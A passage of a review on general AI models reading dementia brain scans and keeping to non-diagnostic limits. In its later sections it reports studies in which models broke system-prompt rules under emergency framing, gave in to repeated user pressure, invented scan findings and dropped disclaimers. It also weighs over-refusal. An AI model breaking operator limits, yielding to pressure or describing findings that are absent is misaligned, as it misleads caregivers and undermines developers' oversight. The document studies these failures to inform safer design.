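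*S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to what a dementia caregiver would ask. Three doctors drew boxes around the areas where Alzheimer's tends to cause shrinkage on about 12,000 MRI slices from OASIS, a public collection that includes people with dementia. The researchers also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, draw its own boxes. They trained smaller medical models on either the doctors' boxes or GPT-4.1's, then compared the trained models' boxes with the doctors' on patients who were not in the training data.

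Overlap here is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. This measure is strict, so two identical boxes offset sideways by half their width have an overlap of only a third (0.5 / 1.5). A medical model called ExGra-Med reached 25.3 percent after training on the doctors' boxes and 4.3 percent after training on GPT-4.1's.

The comparison tests GPT-4.1 only indirectly, through models trained on the boxes it drew. But those models' own boxes almost completely missed their targets, so GPT-4.1's boxes were probably in the wrong places too, and the researchers show several examples in which they were misplaced or missing. If a model can't find the hippocampus on a slice, its remark that the hippocampus looks small isn't based on the image.

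### Noticing an abnormality

How likely a model is to detect an abnormality depends heavily on its type. In Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues' final round, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.912 on tumours, 0.642 on strokes, 0.623 on multiple sclerosis and 0.083 on the mixed category of other abnormalities. It scored 0.623 on normal brains, which matters for families because many of their scans show only ordinary ageing.

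Even these scores may overstate the models' ability. Every CT image in the collection shows either a stroke or a normal brain, and every FLAIR image shows either multiple sclerosis or a normal brain. A model that associates CT with stroke and FLAIR with multiple sclerosis, as medical texts often do, could get many answers right without detecting the damage. The tumour score is also a poor guide to how well a model would read dementia scans. Many tumours are distinct masses, and most of the tumour images came from patients who had received a contrast dye that makes such masses stand out. To recognise atrophy, a model would instead have to notice that normal parts of the brain are smaller than they should be for the person's age.

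*NeuroQA* (Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgment more directly, with 56,953 questions about whole three-dimensional MRIs from 12 collections, two of them from Alzheimer's research. One sample question is whether both hippocampi are within the normal range for volume. The best general model answered 47.5 percent of the yes/no and multiple-choice questions correctly, less than the 49.4 percent it would have scored by always picking the most common answer to each type of question without looking at any scan.

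Two clinicians did no better on 100 of the questions, scoring 46.7 and 51.1 percent with a viewer that showed the brain in three planes. The questions were hard partly because of where the answers came from. For many questions, software had measured the brain structures, and the researchers set the cut-off at the median of each group of participants. Nobody can see whether a hippocampus is just above or below the median. Other answers came from medical records and reflected tests whose results don't show on an MRI.

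Given the clinicians' scores, *NeuroQA* is only weak evidence that models detect less in scans than doctors do. It is better evidence that some questions about a dementia scan need a measurement because nobody can answer them just by looking. A general chatbot doesn't take such measurements on its own, but it can still describe the size of the hippocampus.

### Judging the degree

Judging the extent of disease, which a relative would naturally ask about, was the hardest short-answer task in the table. Each of the four models was right less than 20% of the time. AgenticAD's assistant rated both of its test pictures "moderate to severe", and general models have shown very little skill at this kind of judgment.

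For dementia, Le-Duc and colleagues asked models to sort the OASIS slices into no dementia, mild dementia and moderate dementia. They tested four large commercial models, GPT-4.1, OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok-4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and gave them up to 16 worked examples of each category. These models still did worse than much smaller ones that the researchers had trained on the doctors' notes. The best small model classified 60.4 percent of slices correctly, or 64.8 percent when it could use a medical reference library. Answering "no dementia" every time would have scored about 36 percent.

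Those numbers are less reliable than they may appear, for two reasons. All 1,542 test slices came from nine patients, so one unusual brain could shift the result substantially. The categories also came from the Clinical Dementia Rating, which a clinician assigns after interviewing the patient and somebody who knows them well, so the correct answers depended partly on information that wasn't in the scans.

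The same researchers found that ExGra-Med's accuracy rose to 99 percent when they gave it the doctors' boxes and written descriptions of each slice. They conclude that describing the scan correctly is the hard part and the rest is almost trivial. That may be too optimistic, because a single slice doesn't determine how well somebody manages at home. Accuracy of 99 percent therefore suggests that the doctors' wording revealed the category, at least to a model trained on thousands of similar notes.

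Some families have scans from two years and want to know whether things have got worse. Lan and colleagues designed their test around such comparisons. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 50.2 percent of the questions about changes in a lesion and 32.0 percent of those about the course of a disease over several examinations. In their longer answers, models often mentioned the right abnormality but reversed the direction of the change or attached it to the wrong date. A son could read that his mother's condition was stable when the second scan showed it had progressed.

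The researchers also broke 70 cases into six linked steps, from finding the abnormality on the first scan to summing up the latest one. GPT-5 got all six steps right in one case, and GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in none. A certified oncologist completed eight of ten cases in a multiple-choice version. That task was easier and the sample was tiny, but the result suggests that the images contained most of the answers.

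### Linking it to a cause

Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues tested models that had only five broad diagnoses to choose from. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.577, and GPT-5 Chat scored 0.561. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.376 in the first round, in which about 13 percent of its answers broke the required format. When the models had to identify the subtype, such as the kind of tumour or stroke, Gemini's score fell to 0.323 and GPT-5 Chat's to 0.234.

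The models also had to give confidence ratings. The average gap between these ratings and actual accuracy was about 19 percentage points for GPT-5 Chat and 23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Putting labelled examples in the prompt and switching to a model with medical training both help less than a developer might hope. With 20 examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 0.564 to 0.612 and GPT-4o from 0.517 to 0.595, but Qwen 2.5-VL dropped from 0.358 to 0.205. Google's MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model, scored 0.419 without examples and 0.557 with them. With examples, it beat some larger general models but scored below the leading ones from Google and OpenAI when they had the same examples.

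None of those diagnoses was a dementia. *An Explainable Diagnostic Framework for Neurodegenerative Dementias via Reinforcement-Optimized LLM Reasoning* (Zamai, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative test for dementia. It used conventional software to turn each MRI into a written report, then had language models diagnose from the text alone.

Their software first outlines more than 132 structures in the three-dimensional scan. It divides the volume of each structure by the volume of the inside of the skull, because people with bigger heads have bigger brains. It then compares the result with a reference built from 2,944 scans of healthy people:

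deviation score = (person's ratio − expected ratio for age and sex) / normal spread

Suppose a man's left hippocampus takes up 0.20 percent of the space in his skull, and healthy men of his age average 0.25 percent with a standard deviation of 0.025 percentage points. His score is (0.20 − 0.25) / 0.025 = −2, so his hippocampus is two standard deviations below average. The software converts each score into a word on a seven-point scale and writes a report that groups the findings by region and notes differences between left and right. The language model reads this report, reasons about it and ranks the possible diagnoses.

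Wunsch and Hier report how well models sorted 615 MRIs into normal ageing, Alzheimer's, frontotemporal dementia and primary progressive aphasia, a dementia that begins with language problems. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, reached a balanced accuracy of 55.5 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy in each of the four categories, so random guessing would score 25 percent. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 68.4 percent after Zamai and colleagues tuned it for the task.

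GPT-4o named the wrong category nearly half the time, even though other software had already found the anatomy, measured it and graded the shrinkage. Some of these errors reflect the limits of the scan itself, since the patterns of different dementias overlap and the report contained no history or cognitive tests. A current model might do better with the same report. GPT-4o only had to infer the cause here, but a model given a caregiver's screenshot must also read the image. More accurate image reading would fix many wrong descriptions but still leave a lot of doubt about the cause.

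### Systems trained on dementia scans

Most reports of AI that detects Alzheimer's from an MRI with more than 90 percent accuracy are about a different kind of system from a chatbot, such as the two retrained scan classifiers in the review by Adiniaev and colleagues. A developer may still be tempted to cite such reports in support of a chatbot.

Nie and colleagues (2026) retrained LLaVA, an open multimodal model, to sort MRI and PET scans into Alzheimer's, mild cognitive impairment and normal. Its accuracy was 0.94 on ADNI, the American research collection it had trained on, but 0.89 on OASIS and 0.86 on NACC, two outside collections. The 0.94 is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several versions of the model on the ADNI test scans and reported the best one.

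Accuracy fell more steeply for Chen and colleagues' (2025) system, from 0.97 on ADNI to 0.81 on OASIS, although OASIS should have been easier because the system only had to tell Alzheimer's from normal. The system also predicted people's scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short memory and thinking test. Its predictions accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores on ADNI, but only 25 percent on outside data.

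As with StateViewer, we can infer little about a chatbot from these results. The retrained models learned from thousands of labelled dementia scans, and each can return only one of a few labels, so they can't make the errors a chatbot can make in a written description, such as inventing a tumour or misplacing a lesion. The scans came from research projects, which choose their participants and follow set scanning protocols. If anything, the results on outside data are a reason for caution, because a phone photograph of a hospital monitor differs from ADNI scans much more than OASIS scans do.

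The review has even less evidence on invented content, which only two of its eleven studies counted. In one, GPT-4 made up 3 cognitive test scores while extracting them from clinical notes, and the older LLaMA-2 made up 27. In the other, clinicians found no fabrications in ChatGPT's answers to 60 posts by caregivers. Both studies used text, and none of the eleven counted how often a model describes something that isn't on the scan.

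More recent systems divide the work between specialised parts. *MEMOIR-VLM* (Gidwani, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) combines an image encoder, trained on 1,889 people from ADNI, with cognitive test scores and a genetic marker. In 474 other people held out for testing, it separated dementia from normal ageing with 91.3 percent balanced accuracy, but only 68.2 percent when mild cognitive impairment was a third option. In 1,048 people from an outside collection, it separated normal from impaired with 78.7 percent balanced accuracy.

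A language model then answered questions with the help of similar past cases. When the researchers hid those cases' diagnoses from the language models, none diagnosed better than a simple majority vote among the cases, which scored 67.3 percent. The researchers recommend leaving the diagnosis to the encoder and using the language model to explain.

*A Multidisciplinary AI Board for Multimodal Dementia Characterization and Risk Assessment* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Cerebra, a system that uses health records, doctors' notes and any available imaging rather than a single picture. It shows the result to a clinician on a dashboard. The researchers evaluated it with data from four American health systems. Its AUROC for predicting who would receive a dementia diagnosis within three years was 0.80. This means that, given one random person who goes on to develop dementia and one who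 doesn't, it has an 80% chance of giving the first a higher risk score, where guessing would have a 50% chance. The best of the general language models in the comparison, which included GPT-4o and GPT-5, reached 0.68 from a written version of the same data. Experienced physicians' risk estimates were 17.5 percentage points more accurate when they used Cerebra.

Imaging is almost optional in Cerebra's design. The Indiana data had no images, and the Florida images were scans of the eye. The results support giving a trained clinician an organised view of the whole record, but not giving a relative an interpretation of one scan slice.

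### Describing things that aren't there

Besides missing findings, general models also describe findings that aren't in the image. Le-Duc and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a slice from a dementia dataset. Doctors had recorded no atrophy on the slice, only a widened cleft beside the hippocampus. GPT-4.1 reported a lesion in the left frontal region that was pressing on the brain around it, even though the researchers had supplied the correct dementia category with the image. They found enough errors of this sort to warn against training other models on GPT-4.1's descriptions, but they don't say how frequent the errors were.

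The simplest way to check whether an answer depends on the image is to leave the image out. Abbasi and colleagues cite work by Asadi and colleagues in which leading models kept 70 to 99 percent of their accuracy on medical image questions when given no image. A model that scored 60 percent with the images would score between 42 and 59 percent without them.

A model can answer correctly from the text alone because questions contain clues. "Where is the tumour?" implies that there is one, and in many sets of questions "yes" is correct more often than "no". At first, a strategy that used only the text got more than 80 percent of Abbasi and colleagues' own questions right. They then balanced the yes and no answers, spread the correct options evenly over the four positions and removed the names of the source collections, some of which would have hinted at a disease. The text-only score fell to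 44.6 percent, not far above the 39.5 percent expected from guessing. High scores on older medical image tests may therefore depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

Lan and colleagues got a different result when they picked 120 questions, half of which GPT-5.4 had answered correctly, and repeated them without the images. Its accuracy fell from 50 to 9.2 percent, so the questions did require the images. The test can't show whether GPT-5.4 invented findings when the images were missing, because a sensible reply that no scan was attached would also have counted as wrong.

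Another check is to change the image. Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers digitally erased lesions from brain scans and the models still gave the original diagnosis. In their own work, DeepSeek-R1, which they tried and then excluded, described brain MRIs of stroke patients as chest images with pneumonia. DeepSeek released R1 as a text-only model, so it may have written these findings without receiving the images in a usable form.

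Language models also elaborated on fabricated clinical details in up to 82 percent of cases in tests by Omar and colleagues (2025), cited by Adiniaev and colleagues. That figure is the worst result, not the average, and the written cases included no images. But the same problem could arise when relatives ask about a scan. A daughter might write, "Mum has just been diagnosed with Alzheimer's. Can you point out the shrinkage?" The message names both the disease and the finding, so a model could convincingly describe a shrunken hippocampus from those words alone. If her mother's hippocampi were normal for her age, the daughter couldn't tell from the answer.

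None of these studies tested a general model with such leading questions about real dementia scans, so the rate of invented atrophy is unknown. A researcher could measure it fairly easily by showing a model normal scans with and without a sentence about an Alzheimer's diagnosis, then counting how often its answers mention atrophy.

### What a ban on diagnosis leaves untouched

Barring a model from diagnosing doesn't make it better at finding the hippocampus, noticing a bleed or grading shrinkage, and the descriptions it can still give depend on those abilities. For example, a model might answer, "The ventricles are moderately enlarged and the left hippocampus looks small. Only your doctor can say what this means." Both observations could be false, even though the answer contains no diagnosis and sends the caregiver to a doctor.

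A false description may be harder for a caregiver to catch than a false diagnosis. Most people understand that "this is Alzheimer's" is a big claim for a chatbot to make from one picture, and they may want a second opinion. But "the left hippocampus looks small" sounds like something a trained person could see at a glance, and a caregiver without that training can't check it. Adding a referral to a doctor doesn't correct the error, because the caregiver can still assume that the observation is sound and only its meaning is uncertain.

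AgenticAD's instructions tell the model to identify the scan and then describe what it observes. General models have been good at identifying scans but bad at describing what they show, so a rule that matched the evidence would leave out the description. The assistant could say what type of scan it is, explain what such scans can and can't show, and put the radiologist's findings into plain words. Without a radiologist's report, it would not comment on whether anything in the scan looks small, enlarged or abnormal.

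## Whether models keep to an instruction not to diagnose

In tests of medical conversations, models sometimes broke instructions similar to a rule against diagnosing or describing scans, especially when the user described an emergency. In other tests, models that first answered carefully often became less careful when the user kept asking. Most of this evidence comes from text conversations about other illnesses, so it is a better guide to how such instructions fail than to how often they would fail with dementia scans.

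### Four ways to break the limit

A 76-year-old man's MRI report describes mild volume loss, with a Scheltens grade of 2 on the left and 1 on the right, and gives no cause. His son pastes the report into an assistant and asks what it means. The invented answers below show four ways the assistant could break the instruction not to diagnose, and how it could follow it.

| How the answer breaks the limit | An answer that breaks it | An answer that stays within it |
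|---|---|---|
| Naming a disease | "The shrinkage near the hippocampus shows that your father has Alzheimer's." | "The report describes some shrinkage around the hippocampus, which helps the brain form new memories. It doesn't give a cause." |
| Ranking several diseases | "Alzheimer's is the most likely cause, then vascular dementia, then frontotemporal dementia." | "Ordinary ageing and several diseases can cause changes like these. His doctor will need his history and memory tests to tell them apart." |
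| Giving a severity grade that fits only one disease | "The shrinkage on the left suggests Braak tangle stage IV." | "The radiologist graded the shrinkage 2 out of 4 on the left and 1 on the right. The grade describes how much there is, not what caused it." |
| Recommending treatment | "He should start donepezil soon, because it works best early." | "Whether a medicine would help depends on the cause. You could ask his doctor which tests are still to come." |

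Only the first is an outright diagnosis. The other three imply a diagnosis and are harder to catch, because a developer who searched the answers for "your father has" would not find them. A list of possible diseases can imply a diagnosis even without a stated ranking, as AgenticAD's lists did.

The severity grade and the treatment don't name a disease, but the son can look up which one they imply in seconds. Braak tangle stages describe how far the protein tangles of Alzheimer's have spread through the brain, and doctors prescribe donepezil mainly for Alzheimer's. The Braak answer also goes beyond what the scan can show, since an ordinary MRI doesn't show tangles. The Scheltens grade is different because it describes shrinkage from any cause, and a radiologist assigned it.

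An assistant can mention a disease without breaking the instruction not to diagnose. If the radiologist had written "suggestive of Alzheimer's disease", the assistant could explain what the radiologist meant without adding its own opinion, and it would be useless if it refused. The hardest case is probably the son who asks, "Could this be Alzheimer's?" The assistant could reasonably reply that this kind of shrinkage occurs in people with and without Alzheimer's, so the report isn't enough to tell. That reply names only the disease he asked about.

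### Instructions in an emergency

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether two language models would stay within the US criteria for decision-support software that regulators don't treat as a medical device. Their preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), gives the prompt and detailed results.

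The models were the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. The prompt described the model as a decision-support tool in a doctor's office that could only provide information to support a health professional, and could not replace or direct that professional's judgment. It explained that a specific diagnosis or treatment directive would break these rules, especially in an urgent decision about a severe illness.

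The researchers wrote five scenarios and made three requests in each. They first asked for advice about preventive care for a hypothetical patient. Then they described an emergency, which was cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, stroke or opioid overdose, depending on the scenario. Finally they made a plea that included the words "I am just an intern and I don't know what to do". They ran each scenario five times, so each model gave 25 answers to each type of request.

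Both models followed the rules in their final answers about preventive care, but in four runs Llama 3 began to give forbidden advice and then replaced it with an apology. In the emergencies, GPT-4 broke the rules in all 25 answers and Llama 3 in 13. After the intern's plea, GPT-4 broke them in 20 and Llama 3 in 9. Weissman later told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the models went beyond the criteria even when the prompt included one or more examples of acceptable answers.

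The emergency always came after the preventive question, so the study can't fully separate the effect of urgency from that of a longer conversation. But there were fewer failures at the third request, which suggests that length alone didn't cause them.

Advice that broke the rules was often appropriate. GPT-4 recommended calling emergency services in every scenario, and it suggested naloxone for the overdose and epinephrine for the allergic reaction, both of which bystanders can give. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That judgment is hard to reconcile with their table, in which Llama 3 recommends aspirin for the stroke, the allergic reaction and the overdose. Aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding, and only a scan can show whether bleeding is the cause.

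The 100 percent failure rate is partly a result of the prompt, which forbade specific treatment directives in situations where a helpful person would give them. Developers of a dementia assistant can avoid much of this conflict by limiting only what it says about the disease and still allowing urgent advice, because "call an ambulance now" doesn't require a diagnosis. The study's prompt was also written for a tool for doctors. The study is old for this field, and newer models may follow such a prompt more closely.

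### When patients ask what they have

A Google system has come closer to what a family assistant would have to do. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted AMIE, Google's research system for medical consultations, to interview patients without giving them a diagnosis. The system passed its conclusions to a doctor, who decided what to tell the patient.

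Actors played patients in 60 scripted cases and typed their side of the conversation. The researchers had told the actors not to expect a diagnosis, but the scripts required them to raise concerns and ask questions, including about diagnoses. Independent physicians checked the transcripts for individual medical advice.

The system avoided such advice in 90 percent of the consultations. Under the same rule, nurse practitioners and physician assistants avoided it in 91.7 percent, and primary care doctors in 71.7 percent. The doctors' result suggests that the rule is hard for people to follow too, at least for those who normally give diagnoses.

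With 60 consultations, 90 percent compliance means six failures, and the true failure rate could plausibly be about 5 to 20 percent. Even at 5 percent, if 1,000 families used a public assistant, about 50 would get advice that the developer had meant to prevent.

The system also had a second agent that screened each reply for medical advice before the patient saw it and could rewrite the reply up to three times. Vedadi and colleagues added this agent because they thought a model tuned to be helpful might ignore its instructions and offer a diagnosis if a worried patient asked for one. They don't report how often the system would have failed without it, so the 90 percent can't be credited to the prompt alone. The system ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. AgenticAD's Multimodal Agent used an experimental version of the same model, and its developers don't describe a second agent that checks its output.

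Vedadi and colleagues define medical advice too broadly for a dementia assistant. Their definition covers any recommendation tailored to the patient, including tests and referrals, so an assistant that followed it strictly couldn't tell the son to ask his father's doctor about a memory test. A developer could use only the part about diagnoses, which covers any specific diagnosis based on the person's symptoms, history or test results, and write a separate rule for referrals.

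### When the caregiver keeps asking

Few people would stop asking after being told "only a doctor can tell you". The son might reply that he has lived with his father for years and knows this isn't normal ageing. He might add that his sister thinks it's Alzheimer's, that an article he read described the same pattern, and that he just wants a straight answer.

In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) measured how models respond to this sort of pressure. They wrote 600 conversations of five messages each, in which a patient holds an unsafe belief, for example that a worrying symptom can wait. After the opening question, the patient cites personal experience, then friends and family, then an article or video, and finally demands that the model agree. They ran the conversations on 20 models and used another language model to judge the answers. On a sample, its labels closely matched those of two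 human annotators.

The models agreed with the unsafe belief in 5.9 percent of their first answers, 58.5 percent after the appeal to personal experience, and 75.7 percent by the last message. Along the way, agreement fell to 39.0 percent after the patient mentioned friends and family, mostly because the models became noncommittal.

Joy and Farhan also tried an explicit instruction not to give in to the user. It lowered the share of unsafe answers across all five messages from 58.0 to 43.9 percent and delayed the first failure by less than one message on average. With the instruction, 77.8 percent of conversations still contained at least one unsafe answer.

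Most of the 20 models were small or fairly old, so these rates probably overstate the problem for the best current models. GPT-5.4 Mini did much better than the rest, with 21.9 percent of its answers unsafe, but it still failed at least once in half of its conversations.

Stronger models also gave in, even when the user didn't argue, in *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026). *TAF-MED* tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with no system prompt. In each of 500 conversations, a seriously ill user announced a plan to treat the illness without a doctor and asked for help with medication. Two fixed follow-ups then rephrased the request, for example by asking what doctors usually prescribe or what another person in that situation would take.

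Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe answer, 61.4 percent later contained guidance the user could act on, usually in the next reply. The rate ranged from 24.4 percent for Grok 4.3 to 96.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A caregiver could rephrase a question in the same way without meaning to get around anything. For example, a caregiver who uploads his father's scan and then asks, "What would a neurologist normally think of a scan like this?" is asking for a diagnosis, even though the question is worded as a request for general education.

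Neither study used images or tested a ban on diagnosing. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) used images, but it tested whether a model sticks to a diagnosis, not whether it withholds one. It gave the model 60 questions from Italy's state medical examination, with either the real image or a blank one. When the user claimed a consensus for a different answer, the model dropped its diagnosis 94.4 percent of the time with the real image and 98.1 percent with the blank one. In all 110 cases where it switched straight away, it chose the answer the user had argued for.

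When the user expressed doubt without giving an argument, the model changed its verdict an average of 7.4 times over ten turns, compared with 1.9 times when the user claimed a consensus. How firmly the model kept to its answer was not a useful sign of whether it had seen the image. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) describes a similar weakness in text conversations, where users who explored alternative explanations made the model less likely to keep its first position and could get it to confirm a wrong self-diagnosis.

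A diagnosis that the son gets on his fifth attempt is therefore even less reliable than one the model offers at once. If he has mentioned Alzheimer's in every message, the model may only be repeating his own suspicion, and he could easily mistake that for a second opinion.

Developers who test only the first answer will miss these failures. AgenticAD's imaging page takes no follow-up questions, so it happens to avoid them. A chat assistant could limit the number of replies about one scan or repeat the instruction not to diagnose in the prompt before each reply, although the tests don't show how well either would work.

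### What a longer prompt improved

A system prompt can also contain information. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Informal Caregivers of Persons With Early-Stage Dementia by Large Language Models*, compared ordinary ChatGPT-4o from late 2024 with a version they prompted for dementia caregivers. They based the prompts on 90 caregiving questions and answers they developed with community health workers and a nurse practitioner.

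Both versions answered 32 new questions in text. In one question, a woman describes her forgetful, confused husband and asks how to tell whether this is just ageing or something more serious. Twelve people rated the answers on a seven-point scale without knowing which version had written them. The paper calls them experts. Most were nurses, physicians or social workers, but two were informal caregivers. Six people rated each answer on nine measures, so each version received 192 ratings per measure.

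The prompted version did significantly better than ordinary ChatGPT on actionable advice and relevance. The two did not differ significantly in accuracy, understanding of the question, clarity, trustworthiness, balance or freedom from harmful content. The researchers also report that satisfaction improved, but the average they give for the prompted version (4.58) is lower than the one for ordinary ChatGPT (5.44), so satisfaction fell unless those averages are a mistake.

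The interviews suggest that the prompt helped where it did because raters liked the phone numbers, web links and local details in the prompted answers. The developers' question-and-answer pairs were full of these. Developers shouldn't expect the same gain from a longer prompt for a scan reader, because a prompt can supply a helpline number that the model would otherwise leave out, but not the ability to recognise a shrunken hippocampus.

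The dementia prompt may also have made implied diagnoses more likely. One rater, a social worker, noticed that the prompted version responded as if the person had dementia or cognitive decline, and she wondered whether anyone had given it that information. This is only one comment, but it is plausible that instructions focused on helping dementia families would lead a model to treat any forgetful person as having dementia. A prompt for a scan assistant should therefore state that the person may not have dementia.

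Zhou and colleagues didn't ask either version to avoid diagnosing, so their results don't show whether a model would follow that instruction. Their accuracy scores are also impressions, not comparisons with a fixed set of correct answers. Still, their test is the closest to the people a dementia assistant would serve.

### What a refusal withholds

A serious argument against strict limits is that answering every question with "ask your doctor" doesn't help a family who can't understand their report and may wait weeks for an appointment. A physician in Zhou and colleagues' study complained about the prompted version's advice to find a doctor. "I know I need to do that," she said, and she wanted to know which doctor to see. On this point she preferred ordinary ChatGPT's answers because they directed people to their own primary care doctor.

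How much users lose when a model refuses depends on how good its answer would have been. *JMed48k* (2026), a collection of Japanese medical licensing questions, tested this by removing the images from questions that needed them. GPT-5 declined to answer 260 of these questions. When told to guess, it answered 250 of the 260 and got 25 percent right, compared with about 20 percent for random guessing, so its refusals had withheld almost nothing useful.

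The same reasoning applies to scans. If the son uploads a slice without a report, he loses very little when the model doesn't suggest a cause, because its suggestions are so often wrong. He would lose much more if it refused to explain a radiologist's report. If models become much better at reading scans, caregivers will lose more when models withhold a suggested cause, and developers should reconsider the limit.

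PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that larger models and those with better reasoning showed more restraint but weren't reliably safer or more likely to recommend every critical action. A developer who switches to a stronger model may therefore get one that holds back more and still leaves out critical advice.

An answer can omit advice the user needs while also giving advice it shouldn't. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* examined 40 answers from each of four chatbots to questions about straightening teeth. The reviewers had safety concerns about 15 percent of ChatGPT's answers, 20 percent of Claude's, 42.5 percent of Copilot's and 62.5 percent of Gemini's. Of the 25 Gemini answers that concerned them, 15 failed to refer the user for a needed examination and 21 steered the user towards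 one treatment, clear aligners, so at least 11 did both (15 + 21 − 25 = 11).

Dentistry is very different from dementia care, but an assistant that explains brain scans could easily make the same two mistakes. It might suggest the dementia drug donepezil and fail to mention that sudden confusion needs a doctor the same day. The developer needs the assistant to say less about treatment and more about getting help, so making it more cautious in general wouldn't necessarily fix both mistakes.

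### Whether a disclaimer helps

Many developers rely on disclaimers as well as limits. General models used to add disclaimers fairly often when people asked about medical images, but most have largely stopped.

For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou collected 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions, but no brain scans. They submitted each image three times to models released between 2023 and 2025, with a question such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" They then searched the answers for phrases like "I am an AI" and "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and reviewed them by hand. They didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, because it doesn't describe the model's limitations.

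In one study, disclaimers appeared in 19.6 percent of image answers from the 2023 models and 1.05 percent from the 2025 models. The rate for mammograms in OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 11.7 percent in the May 2024 version to 1.7 percent in August and zero in November.

The 2025 average doesn't match the rates that the same preprint gives for each model.

| 2025 model | Mammograms | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
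|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.9% | 68.8% | 26.0% |

A simple average of these twelve figures is about 10.4 percent, ten times the reported 1.05 percent. Without Gemini, the average is about 0.3 percent, which doesn't match either. The same calculation for the two 2023 models gives about 20 percent, close to the reported 19.6, so the averaging method probably doesn't explain the mismatch. The version published in October 2025 also gives 1.05 percent, according to Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*.

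The safest reading is that by early 2025 disclaimers had almost vanished from three companies' answers about images but were still common in Google's. The difference matters for an assistant like AgenticAD's, which runs on Google's Gemini, though its system prompt could easily raise or lower the rate of disclaimers.

Sharma and colleagues found more disclaimers on images with worrying findings than on normal ones, and found that models which diagnosed more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. A family using a newer model may therefore get a more accurate reading with less warning that it could be wrong.

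Models tested in 2025 still sent most people to doctors, despite the fall in disclaimers. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, put 227 real patient questions to four models in July 2025 and counted both referrals and disclaimers. Of the 908 answers, 97 percent told the user to see a professional, at least if the symptoms continued or got worse. Grok 3 gave an explicit or urgent referral in 89 percent of its answers, although it had included no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' test, even on written questions. Reis and colleagues tested only text, so the referral rate for scans could be different.

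A developer can easily put a disclaimer on every answer by building it into the web page, as AgenticAD did, so the decline matters most to people who use a general chatbot directly. But users can easily overlook a fixed disclaimer. Gregory reports in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google plays down the safety warnings on the AI summaries above its search results.

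The evidence is less clear on whether people who do notice a disclaimer act differently. Reis and colleagues cite one study in which disclaimers had little effect on how people perceived AI-generated content, and another in which people who heard one were more likely to contact a health professional. These results are compatible, since someone can believe an answer and still call the doctor.

Suppose the assistant tells the son that his father's scan "looks like Alzheimer's" and adds that it is not a doctor. The disclaimer is true, but it gives him no reason to think the reading is wrong and no idea how often such readings are wrong. He may benefit by making an appointment sooner, but he may also spend the weeks before it believing that his father has Alzheimer's.

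To test whether an assistant keeps to a non-diagnostic limit, developers should ignore the disclaimer and score the rest of the answer. Jamil and Schmitt did not count an answer as safe if it contained medication guidance that the user could act on, even when it also included a warning or a referral. Joy and Farhan took much the same approach to answers that included safe caveats but still supported the patient's unsafe belief.

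## How the assistant should send people to urgent care

An assistant that is barred from diagnosing can still give urgent advice, and some caregivers who upload a scan will need it. Escalation means telling a user to contact a clinician or emergency services, and how soon. The assistant can base this advice on what the caregiver reports about the person or on what the scan seems to show. It should give much more weight to the caregiver's report, because general models often misread brain scans, while a wife can usually tell that her husband's speech has changed since breakfast.

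### What the caregiver reports

The advice on confusion in the table below follows the NHS's public page *How to tell if someone is confused*. The head injury advice comes from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England. NICE wrote it for remote services such as telephone helplines, whose staff, like the assistant, can't examine the person. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a test of the advice chatbots give patients, treats one-sided weakness as a reason to send someone for emergency care immediately. The last row comes from a safety notice by the FDA (2025), the US drug regulator.

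| What the caregiver reports | What the assistant should advise | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden confusion | Emergency department or ambulance now | NHS |
| Forgetfulness or confusion that has grown gradually | An ordinary GP appointment | NHS |
| New weakness on one side | Ambulance now | Hua and colleagues |
| A head injury, then a seizure, trouble staying awake, or new problems with speech, strength or vision | Ambulance now | NICE |
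| A head injury with a brief blackout, memory loss, vomiting, a lasting headache or changed behaviour, or in someone taking blood thinners | Emergency department | NICE |
| Headache, confusion, dizziness, nausea, vision changes, trouble walking or a seizure in someone taking lecanemab | Call the prescriber or go to the emergency department right away | FDA |

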